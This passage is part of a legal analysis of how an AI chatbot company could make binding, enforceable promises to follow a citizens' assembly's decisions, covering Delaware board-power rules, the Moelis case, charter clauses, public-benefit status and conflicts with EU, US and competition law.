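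The board is likely to use the exit clause once keeping its promise starts to cost the company money. Suppose that a year after the assembly forbids tailored political messages, a rival is earning $300 million a year from them. The chatbot company's directors consult their lawyers and announce that their duty to stockholders requires them to compete. If the clause applies whenever the board "determines in good faith" that its duties require a departure, the convener will struggle to prove that the directors did not believe what they said.

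A board takes a legal risk if it lets a more independent body decide whether the exception applies. In *ACE v. Capital Re* (1999), a merger agreement barred a board from talking to rival bidders unless its lawyers advised that its fiduciary duties required the talks. The judge thought the term was probably invalid, because directors must decide for themselves what their duties require. An outside lawyer should therefore not have the last word on what the directors owe to stockholders, but could more safely decide whether an assembly's rule would break election law, since that is a question about what the law allows the company to do.

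The directors' decision can still be challenged in court. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance* (2026), Laster approved a settlement over an agreement that gave an insurance company's founders the right to approve major decisions. The new terms let the directors act without that approval if they "reasonably determine" that this is "necessary to comply with" their fiduciary duties. In most cases they must first give the founders notice and a chance to speak at a board meeting. The founders can sue if they think the board's conclusion was unreasonable. Laster described the standard as tight and compared it to the closer review that courts apply to the sale of a company.

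The word "necessary" would help an assembly a great deal, because Delaware law usually lets directors choose between a profitable policy and a more cautious one. Directors who could lawfully keep the assembly's rule would struggle to show that abandoning it was necessary. The chatbot company could adopt the *Goosehead* wording, give the convener the same right to be heard that the founders have, and provide that any departure from the assembly's rule lasts only until a new assembly has considered the board's reasons.

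### The Moelis case

The most important recent dispute over section 141(a) involved Ken Moelis, a founder who wanted to keep control of his investment bank, Moelis & Company, when it went public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required his written consent for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing senior officers, approving the budget and changing the company's name. Other terms were meant to keep his nominees in the majority on the board.

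By the time of the ruling, Moelis owned about 6.5% of the equity, but special shares gave him roughly 40% of the votes. A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, had sued in March 2023. The company replied that all contracts restrict boards, and that if a court struck this one down, no supply contract or bank loan would be safe.

In February 2024 Laster rejected that argument. He held that a court should first ask whether a contract is an ordinary commercial agreement or an arrangement for governing the company. Only a governance arrangement has to pass the *Abercrombie* test. He listed seven features that help tell the two apart, none decisive. Five are particularly relevant to a contract between an AI company and a convener.

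| Feature | Commercial contract | Governance arrangement | Convener's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party | Supplier, customer or lender | Stockholder, director or officer | Outside organisation |
| Main subject | An exchange of goods, services or money | Who controls which decisions | Who controls the chatbot's rules |
| Reason for restricting the board | To protect the exchange | Control is the aim | Control is the aim |
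| Usual remedy | Damages | Court order | Court order |
| Duration | Limited, or the company can end it | Long or indefinite | Long enough to bind later boards |

The convener's contract looks like a governance arrangement, except for the identity of the other party. A fee for running the assembly would make the contract look more commercial but would not explain why the convener needed power over the company's products.

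Laster found that Moelis's consent rights, taken together, covered almost everything the board might do, and he held them invalid. He said calling them vetoes would have made no difference. He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful. A single veto over tailored political messages would leave the board free to run the rest of the business, so it would have a better chance of being upheld than Moelis's 18 consent rights. But Laster also pointed to cases in which restricting just one power broke the rule.

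Not all Delaware judges have taken this approach. In *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), the Court of Chancery argued that judges should examine such contracts for breaches of fiduciary duty and stop treating them as violations of section 141(a). It reasoned that a board uses its authority when it signs a five-year energy contract, and that companies need to be able to make credible commitments. This view would help an AI company that had good reasons for its promise. Laster replied that it conflicts with several Supreme Court decisions, and the existing cases seem to support him. He said Moelis could instead have put most of these rights in its charter, for example by attaching them to a single special share.

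#### The legislature's answer

The *Moelis* ruling alarmed companies and their lawyers. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, Neff, Gerber and colleagues say it cast doubt on thousands of stockholder agreements. Within five months, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) had changed the law by adding section 122(18), which lets companies grant stockholders consent rights by contract without putting them in the charter. The bill's official summary acknowledges that this rule differs from the one in *Moelis*.

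Dozens of academics, shareholder advocates and two judges raised concerns about the bill, according to *Delaware Enacts Fast-Tracked Bill that Critics Say Diminishes Shareholders' Rights* (2024), an article by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors. One complaint was that boards could now give broad powers to favoured stockholders without a vote by the others. The final text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, took effect on 1 August 2024. It also covers older contracts, but not lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* case continued under the old law.

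#### The appeal

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) reports that the pension fund lost under the doctrine of laches, which bars a claim after unreasonable delay, because it had sued nine years after the company signed the agreement. The court did not decide whether Moelis's consent rights had violated section 141(a).

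Laches could apply only if the agreement was "voidable", meaning it had effect until someone successfully challenged it. A "void" agreement never has effect, however long people wait to challenge it. Laster explains in *Goosehead* that, under the Supreme Court's new test, an agreement is void only if the company could not have reached the same result by any lawful means. The company could have put Moelis's rights in its charter, so they were at most voidable.

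The same reasoning should apply to most promises to follow an assembly. If a promise could lawfully appear in the charter, it is probably voidable when made in an ordinary contract instead, and a stockholder who objects must challenge it promptly. The company could publish the contract when it signs, so that no stockholder can later claim to have only just learned of it.

The company might also argue in court that its own promise is invalid. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the trustees of a foundation had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them. They later asked the court to declare the agreement invalid, and won. News Corporation promised its stockholders a vote before it extended a poison pill beyond a year, then extended the pill without one. When stockholders sued, it argued that section 141(a) prevented the promise from binding its board. The court refused to dismiss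 the stockholders' claim, but a convener should still insist on a legal form that the company cannot disown.

### A consent right for a convener with one share

Section 122(18) was a response to powerful investors, but its wording may also help an assembly. Despite section 141(a), the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* allows a company to agree with "current or prospective stockholders" not to take a specified action without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". It lists directors and stockholders only as examples of those persons or bodies.

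Suppose the chatbot company sells its convener one share and, in the same contract, promises not to offer tailored political messages unless an assembly consents. On a plain reading of the statute, this consent right is valid. The convener is a stockholder, and the statute sets no minimum holding. The assembly is a "body" and does not seem to need a share of its own. The contract also specifies the forbidden action.

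The convener must make the contract in its capacity as a stockholder. An opponent could argue that the convener is really a contractor that bought a share to get around section 141(a). The convener could answer this better if it had promised something as a stockholder, such as keeping the share for ten years. It must also give the company something in return for its rights, and the board must set the minimum the company will accept. The price of the share might be enough, but a nominal payment for a valuable veto would be open to challenge.

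It is less clear whether section 122(18) would support a direct instruction. The section lets a company promise to take "actions specified in the contract", such as building a tool for detecting tailored messages. A promise to adopt any text that a future assembly writes may not qualify, because nobody can tell from the contract what the company will have to do. The company could reduce the doubt by stating in the contract which subjects the assembly may decide, what kinds of measure it may order and how much those measures may cost.

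Even a valid consent right would have several limits:

- **The charter comes first.** A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter, or one that would be unlawful if it appeared there. A general statement in the charter that the board manages the company does not create a conflict, but a clause that denies the company power to make such contracts would. If the board and stockholders added that clause later, they could argue that it ended the assembly's veto. The contract should therefore require the assembly's consent to any such amendment, as Moelis's agreement required his.
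- **The convener must not run the business.** If a contract empowers the convener to act for the company, for example by changing the chatbot's instructions itself, section 141(a) still applies.
- **The directors are not personally bound.** The contract may impose consequences on the company but not on individual directors, so the convener could seek damages or a court order only against the company.
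- **Fiduciary duties remain.** Directors must consider them when they sign the contract and again when they decide whether to perform or break it. A court may refuse to enforce a contract if the directors breached their duties by making it and the convener helped them.

Courts have yet to work out exactly how these constraints operate, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but the convener would still benefit from holding a share. The bill's summary says that companies may include similar terms in contracts with outsiders under their general power to contract, section 122(13). However, only section 122(18) sets section 141(a) aside. Without a share, the convener would have to persuade a court that its contract was commercial, or that the restriction on the board was modest enough to pass the *Abercrombie* test.

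### Loyalty to stockholders when the public's decision is costly

A board that has the power to follow an assembly can still misuse that power. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. For example, a director of the chatbot company who also ran the convener should stay out of the decision to hire that convener.

When directors have no such conflict, courts usually apply the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Courts presume that the directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were acting in the company's interests, and do not ask whether another choice would have earned more. The directors could give up $50 million a year from political campaigns because they expect the assembly's rule to preserve users' trust, help with recruitment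 or prevent a scandal. A court would be unlikely to interfere even if they turned out to be wrong.

The directors' reasons matter, as *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that published most classified advertisements for free, and eBay owned a little over a quarter of the company. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a poison pill, which they defended as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service. The Court of Chancery struck it down. The judge held that because they had chosen a for-profit company, they had to act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". They had not shown that the culture they wanted to protect produced that value.

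The ruling did not force craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Nobody had challenged its prices, and the judge examined the poison pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors can use takeover defences to protect their own control. But the case would make it harder to defend a board that openly put the public's wishes above its stockholders' interests. If the chatbot company's minutes recorded that the directors would obey the assembly "whatever it costs our investors", a stockholder would have useful evidence against them. The directors would be better protected if they recorded their honest reasons for expecting the company to benefit.

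That is easier to do for a single decision than for a promise that covers many. Directors cannot know that every future assembly's conclusion will benefit the company, but they can judge that the arrangement as a whole is worth having, much as they might sign a long supply contract knowing that some deliveries will cost more than the market price. Limiting the subject and capping the costs would make that judgment easier to defend.

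The problem is smaller in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. OpenAI's charter goes further and requires its directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions. Under both rules, directors must still decide for themselves.

### How British law differs

British law gives directors more freedom to give up future discretion. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgment. A director does not breach this duty by acting "in accordance with an agreement duly entered into by the company" that restricts the directors' later choices, or by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises.

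The Court of Appeal had taken a similar view in *Fulham Football Club v. Cabra Estates* (1992). In return for large payments to the club, Fulham's directors had promised to support a developer's plans for the club's ground. They later wanted to oppose the plans and argued that they could not lawfully give up their freedom to do what was best for the club. The court disagreed, holding that if directors honestly conclude that a contract benefits the company when they sign it, they may bind themselves to do what is needed to carry it out.

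A British chatbot company could therefore sign a contract with a convener without making the convener a shareholder. When signing, its directors would have to believe that the arrangement would promote the company's success for its shareholders, and they would have to respect their other duties when carrying it out. But if an assembly later made an expensive decision, the directors could follow it without breaching their duty to exercise independent judgment.

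Anthropic and OpenAI cannot get this advantage by opening an office in London, because directors' duties are generally governed by the law of the place where the company is incorporated. A British subsidiary could make promises about its own business, but decisions about how to train and release a model would usually remain with its American parent.

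## Duties that stay with the company whatever the public decides

A binding promise sets the company's duties to the assembly but leaves its duties to regulators and injured users unchanged, because they never agreed to the promise. If the company adopts an unlawful rule, it cannot defend itself by showing that the public voted for the rule.

Prohibitions seldom cause this problem, because few laws require anyone to offer a product. The ban on tailored political messages is therefore one of the safest decisions an assembly could make. Conflicts are more likely when an assembly orders the company to act, or permits something the law restricts.

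### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each provider must document how it built the model, give information about it to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

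These duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review.

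A ban on propaganda could easily conflict with the testing duty. If an assembly barred everyone, including the company's own staff, from using the model to write propaganda, the company could no longer measure how well the model manipulates people. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they must assess. The Commission could fine the company for skipping the tests, even if it did so to follow the assembly's decision.

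If an assembly allowed tailored political messages, the company would have to comply with another part of the Act, which classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The Omnibus moved the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If the company launched its service after that date, it would need a risk-management system, human oversight and detailed records, even if the assembly had thought them unnecessary.

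The Code also limits how much responsibility a company can hand over. Providers must decide who oversees, owns and monitors systemic risk, and who checks that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people need staff, money, information and computing power, with oversight from the provider's management bodies. An assembly that meets for a few weekends cannot do this work, although it can set limits for the people who do. California's SB 53 also places its safety duties on the developer.

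### Compensation for harm

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, but some will be late. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

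The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A misleading message about a candidate would rarely cause any of these, but decisions on other subjects could lead to them. For example, an assembly might hear that people in distress feel abandoned when a chatbot abruptly ends a conversation, and decide that the chatbot must keep talking to users who mention suicide. If the chatbot then encouraged a user to self-harm, the company could be liable, even though the assembly's rule may well be the better one.

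The company's best argument would be that the directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect is due to "compliance of the product with legal requirements", and that its charter legally required it to obey the assembly. A court would probably reject this, because accepting it would let any manufacturer escape liability by writing a defect into its own charter. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party, such as the assembly, contributes to the harm, and a contract cannot exclude that liability.

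A veto can cause harm by delaying a fix. A manufacturer is liable for failing to supply necessary safety updates while it controls the software. If the chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice and the company cannot change the chatbot's rules until an assembly meets in six weeks, anyone hurt in the meantime may have a claim against the company. The promise's emergency clause should therefore cover urgent safety updates.

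In the United States, a victim can also sue for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. A jury might accept an assembly's informed view as evidence of what was reasonable, but would not have to follow it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company that lost barges in a storm argued that hardly any tugs carried radios to receive weather warnings. The appeals court held the company liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An assembly can also fail to call for one. AI companies can face negligence claims too. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's death.

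Negligence law still differs between European countries. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) describes renewed calls for one. The European Parliament's centrist groups disagreed over the idea in October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

### Personal data

An assembly that wants to check whether the chatbot treats all political parties fairly might order the company to publish a sample of real conversations. Those conversations would reveal users' political opinions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly than most personal data. The company would usually need each user's explicit consent to publish them. Deleting names might not be enough to hide users' identities, because people mention their jobs, towns and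 families. The company decides how to use the data, so it is the "controller" under the GDPR and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

The law sometimes becomes more permissive. The Omnibus extended the legal basis for using certain personal data to detect bias in AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A fairness test that a company had to refuse in 2025 may therefore be lawful now.

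### Government control over releases

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and that the company concluded that it had to switch off both models for everyone. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

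If an assembly had required Anthropic to offer each new model in every country on the same day, the company would have had to break that rule, because deliberate breaches of US export law can lead to prison. The export order would also have affected an assembly that wanted to try the models before deciding. An assembly that resembles the population includes foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not have given them access without a licence.

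The company may not be able to show the assembly the order that prevents it from carrying out the assembly's decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the June order. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department which legal powers and technical criteria it had used, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

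Informal pressure is harder to classify. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests have become compulsory in practice, although the president's 2 June executive order on AI disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point. A company that had promised an assembly an open launch would have to decide whether such a request excused it from that promise.

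Congress may turn the practice into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which Congress has passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What would change | Effect on an assembly's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside organisations would verify models, without binding federal safety standards | The government could block a release that the assembly had approved |
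| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | The assembly's approval would never be enough by itself |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow | The company could not follow an assembly that wanted faster development or less human oversight |

These proposals would give a regulator the final say on releasing a powerful model, and the SAFE AI Act would also give a regulator the final say on the pace of development. The regulator would permit a release but not require it, so an assembly could still tell the company to wait. The company would still largely decide questions such as political persuasion. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so a company that writes its promise now should provide for a regulator that does not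 yet exist.

### Confidential plans and share prices

An assembly deciding whether the company may sell tailored political messages might need to see sales forecasts and the date of an unannounced launch. If the company's shares trade publicly in the United States, as Anthropic's now do, a securities rule called Regulation FD restricts what it may show the assembly. The rule bars a company from selectively giving important unpublished information to market professionals or to stockholders who are likely to trade on it, and a random sample of 100 people may well include some stockholders.

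The rule makes an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The members could sign such an agreement, and should also promise not to trade in the company's shares until the information is public. The assembly's decision may itself affect the share price, for example if it forbids a product that investors expected to earn a large part of the company's revenue. Because the members know the decision before investors do, the convener should announce it to everyone at once, outside trading hours.

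Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the assembly's work and lets the company hide awkward evidence. The company would do better to publish the briefing material before the assembly meets and withhold only what would reveal a real business secret. An independent reviewer could check what the company marks as confidential, and the restriction on each document should end once the plan becomes public. The agreement must also leave members free to report possible wrongdoing to the securities regulator.

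### Agreements between rival developers

The chatbot company would find the ban on tailored messages easier to accept if its rivals adopted it too. But if three developers agree to obey a joint assembly, and it forbids them all from selling a product, they may have formed an illegal agreement between competitors.

Companies that agree to restrict competition may break antitrust law even if their purpose is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, and held that courts may ask only how an agreement affects competition. In the EU, companies can defend a restrictive agreement if they prove that it brings benefits that consumers share,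 that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. Fines for breaking EU competition law can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Developers could share an assembly with less antitrust risk if it only made recommendations to the group and each company had separately promised to follow them for its own products. But a promise that takes effect only if two rivals make the same one looks like an offer to them. The companies should not discuss prices or release dates, and could ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge the plan. They may also jointly lobby for a law that applies the assembly's rule to everyone. Landemore and Tang's idea of AI companies slowing down together would be safest as a law. If a regulator set the limits under a law such as the SAFE AI Act, the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement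 with one another.

### Whether the participants could be liable

An assembly usually has no legal existence apart from its members, so a claimant would have to sue the members or the convener. A member who votes honestly on a written question faces little risk, but the convener faces more because it is a lasting organisation with money and may hold legal powers over the company.

The risk depends partly on how the company transfers power. If the charter gives an assembly one of the board's powers, section 141(a) also passes on the duties that go with it, so the assembly might owe fiduciary duties to the stockholders. The charter can protect those who exercise the power from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

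A veto is less risky, though its holder can misuse it. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), an investor used its contractual vetoes to cut a software company off from other funding and then imposed its own terms. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that the investor had taken control of the company for that transaction, and had therefore owed fiduciary duties, which it breached. A 2025 amendment to Delaware law narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder, so a convener with one share would now qualify only if it could choose most of the board.

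British law has a broader test. The Companies Act 2006 treats someone as a "shadow director", with many of a director's duties, if the board is accustomed to act on that person's instructions. A single assembly on one question would hardly qualify, but a permanent convener that regularly gave the board binding instructions would come closer.

Conveners can also break other laws directly. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community shared responsibility for notes its members took while preaching door to door. The community was responsible because it organised the preaching, even if it never saw the notes. A convener that helps decide why and how a company uses personal data could similarly become a joint controller under data protection law. In *AC-Treuhand v. Commission* (2015), the same court upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for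 a cartel, although it sold none of the products. A convener that runs a joint assembly for rival developers should take its own legal advice.

The convener faces less risk of product liability as long as the company makes the changes to the chatbot. Even if the company lets the convener change the model directly, the company remains liable under the EU directive, which treats changes that the manufacturer authorises as within the manufacturer's control.

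#### Indemnities and insurance

Few people would join an assembly if a stockholder's lawsuit could cost them their savings, so the company should sign an indemnity, a promise to pay members' legal costs and any damages. Delaware law lets companies indemnify directors, officers, employees and agents who acted in good faith and reasonably believed their actions were not against the company's interests. Assembly members may not belong to any of these groups, and they vote for what they think is right for the public, so they need a separate contract.

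An indemnity may be worth little if the company goes bankrupt, and a company that resents a decision may be slow to pay. Insurance that the company pays for in advance deals with both problems. A standard policy for directors and officers may not cover assembly members, so the policy should name them and the convener and continue for several years after the assembly ends. Neither an indemnity nor insurance will normally protect someone who acts dishonestly, for example by trading on a secret sales forecast. A US federal law protects unpaid volunteers of nonprofits from many negligence claims, but members who receive a fee for taking part may lose that protection.

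#### Decisions and recommendations

The members would be safer still if they only made a recommendation and a legal person, such as a nonprofit company, carried it out. That body would hold the contract with the chatbot company, buy the insurance and appear in court. It would also outlast the assembly, which meets for only a few weekends.

The body's directors could start making the decisions themselves, so its founding documents should require it to enforce every recommendation that is lawful and within the remit, and give it no power to judge whether a recommendation is wise. This gives the members more power, which slightly weakens their legal protection because a court may look at who really decided. The trade-off is reasonable for most companies, since plaintiffs have little reason to sue a member of a large group who votes once on a limited question.

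### Writing the legality exception

The clause that lets an independent lawyer excuse the company from unlawful rules should distinguish between illegality and legal risk. The GDPR forbids the company to publish users' political conversations without a proper legal basis. Under product liability law, the company may keep talking to users in distress, but it must pay if the product is defective and somebody gets hurt. If the exception covered every rule that "may expose the company to liability", the company could escape almost any decision. The exception should apply only where the lawyer concludes that following the rule would probably break the law. A separate limit on costs can deal with expensive but lawful rules.

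An order like the one Anthropic received leaves no time to get the independent lawyer's opinion first. The company should be free to obey a binding order at once, but should have to send the order to the lawyer within a few days, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary. If the law forbids that, the company should tell the convener as much as it lawfully can. If the government only requests a delay, the promise could let the company postpone a launch for 30 days, provided it discloses the request, and require a formal order for any longer delay.

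Many conflicts can be avoided if the lawyer attends the assembly. The lawyer can warn members about a problem while they are still drafting, and members can vote on a fallback so that the company doesn't choose the substitute. The lawyer should explain what the law forbids without recommending one lawful option over another, and the opposing experts should be able to challenge the lawyer's advice in front of the members.

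The assembly should also divide its decision into numbered rules, so that one unlawful rule does not invalidate the others. But some rules make sense only together. Members might accept political advertising in the chatbot only because another rule requires a label on every advertisement. If the labelling rule were found unlawful, the company could still sell political advertisements and would not have to label them. Members should be able to mark such rules as linked, so that the company may not use the permission without the safeguard.

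If the members have chosen no fallback, the company must adopt the nearest lawful version of the rule. Each rule needs a sentence stating its purpose, so that the independent lawyer, rather than the company, can confirm that the substitute is close enough.

| Assembly's decision | Legal obstacle | A close lawful version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the model to write propaganda, even in tests | The AI Act's testing duties | Only a named safety team may do so, in a closed system |
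| The company must publish real political conversations | The GDPR | An independent tester asks the chatbot invented questions and publishes the answers |
| Every new model must launch in all countries on the same day | An export order | The company launches wherever the order allows, and elsewhere within a week of its end |
| The company must agree with its rivals to stop selling tailored messages | Competition law | The company stops selling them and publicly supports a law that would bind its rivals |

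The company should not benefit from a conflict that it created. The promise should therefore provide that obligations the company voluntarily takes on later do not excuse it from following the assembly's decisions. Otherwise, the company could sign a five-year contract to supply tailored messages to a political consultancy and then claim that the assembly's ban on them would force it to break the contract.

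The independent lawyer's opinion that a rule is lawful does not bind a regulator or a court. If a regulator later orders the company to stop following the rule, the company must obey, and this should not count as a breach of its promise. The company should still have to challenge an order that the lawyer considers clearly wrong, at least if it can afford to. The original rule should take effect again automatically once the legal obstacle is gone, because otherwise an order that lasted 18 days could release the company from its promise permanently.

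## Charter clauses and public-benefit status

Most of the limits on a board's promises do not apply to a promise in the charter. Directors have no duty to do what the charter forbids, so they need no fiduciary out, and stockholders cannot accuse them of giving away a decision the charter never gave them. A new company can include such a clause in its original charter. In an existing company, only the board can propose a charter amendment, so stockholders who want an assembly cannot add the clause against the board's wishes.

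### How a charter can refer to an assembly

Delaware law offers two ways to do this. One is to transfer a board power, with its duties, to a "person or persons" under section 141(a). The chatbot company could use this to let its convener set the rules on political persuasion. An assembly may not qualify, because a group with no legal existence is not obviously a person.

A charter could instead take the power away from everyone. Section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a charter to limit the powers of the company, its directors or its stockholders in any way that is not contrary to Delaware law. A charter could therefore forbid the company to sell tailored political messages. But if a later assembly wanted to relax the ban, the company would have to amend its charter.

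Section 102(d) solves this problem by letting most charter provisions depend on facts outside the charter, if the charter "clearly and explicitly" sets out how those facts operate. Its definition of a fact includes "a determination or action by any person or body", which covers an assembly's decisions. Companies mostly use the section for financial terms, such as a dividend that rises and falls with a market interest rate. The section excludes a few provisions, including the company's name and the directors' protection from damages, but it does not exclude limits on the company's powers.

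Bans and conditions fit this second approach best, because nobody outside the company takes on the board's duties. An order to act, such as one to build a tool that detects tailored messages, fits section 141(a) better, with an incorporated convener holding the power.

### A sample clause

The chatbot company could put this article in its charter:

> Article Nine. (1) The Corporation shall not, directly or through any entity it controls, offer a Restricted Service in breach of a Certified Decision.
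>
> (2) A "Restricted Service" is any product that writes messages tailored to influence how a particular person votes.
>
> (3) A "Certified Decision" is a prohibition or condition on Restricted Services that an Assembly adopts under Annex A and that the Convener certifies and publishes.
>
> (4) From the 60th day after publication, a Certified Decision limits the powers of the Corporation and its directors, until a later Certified Decision changes it.
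>
> (5) Any amendment, merger, conversion or other transaction that would remove or weaken this Article requires 90% of the votes of all outstanding stock, or a majority of those votes if an Assembly has approved the change.

Annex A would form part of the charter. It would name the convener and contain the assembly's procedure and the exceptions for illegality and emergencies.

| Phrase | Purpose | Legal basis |
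|---|---|---|
| "directly or through any entity it controls" | Stops the company from moving the service to a subsidiary | Section 102(b)(1), on limiting the company's powers |
| "tailored to influence how a particular person votes" | Keeps the subject narrow, so that the board still runs the rest of the business | Section 102(b)(1) |
| "prohibition or condition" | Prevents an assembly from ordering the company to spend money on a new project | Section 102(b)(1) |
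| "certifies and publishes" | Gives directors, investors and judges a single text to consult | Section 102(d), which requires the outside fact to be "ascertainable" |
| "operates as a limit on the powers" | Explains exactly what the assembly's decision changes | Section 102(d), which requires a clear and explicit effect |
| "90% of the votes … or a majority" | Makes the article hard to remove without an assembly's approval | Section 102(b)(4), on higher votes, together with section 102(d) |

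No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a charter that lets an assembly decide what a company may sell, but the nearest cases are encouraging. In *Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe* (2004), the Court of Chancery upheld a charter that took away the board's power to set a record date, which determines the stockholders who may take part in a decision. The judge read section 102(b)(1) broadly but left open whether a charter could remove the board's role in approving mergers or charter amendments.

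An opponent's best argument would be that Article Nine lets outsiders rewrite the charter without the votes that an amendment requires. The company could answer that section 102(d) expressly allows a provision to depend on another body's determination, and that the stockholders accepted this when they adopted the article or bought their shares. This answer works well when the article covers one kind of product, but it would be much weaker if the article covered "any matter of public concern", because the assembly could then change almost anything about the business.

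Paragraph 4 also works only if the assembly's decision is precise. If members resolved that the chatbot should "take more care with politics", a judge could not tell what the company had lost the power to do. The convener should therefore refuse to certify a decision until the members have worded it so that compliance can be tested.

A charter clause is easier to enforce than a blog post or an ordinary contract. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder ask a court to stop the company from acting beyond its powers, and lets the state's attorney general seek an order against unauthorised business. Neither would have to put a dollar figure on the harm done by a persuasive message. The members of the assembly still could not sue, but a convener who owned one share could. A director who knowingly broke Article Nine would also struggle to claim good faith, and so could lose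 the charter's protection from damages.

### What public-benefit status adds

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

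The law sets no weights for this balance. Section 365(b) treats a director's decision as lawful if the director was informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose an assembly tells the chatbot company to give up $50 million a year in revenue from political campaigns. After reading the assembly's report, a PBC's board could agree in order to protect voters from manipulation, or refuse because it thinks the money would pay for valuable safety research, and Section 365(b) would protect either decision.

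Courts have only begun to interpret these rules. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to, but finds little case law on their directors' duties. The most important ruling so far is *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the Court of Chancery decided on 29 July 2026.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) describes how MPower ran short of cash and turned to two of its lenders, who offered a rescue that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that a committee of directors had not looked hard enough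 for a better deal.

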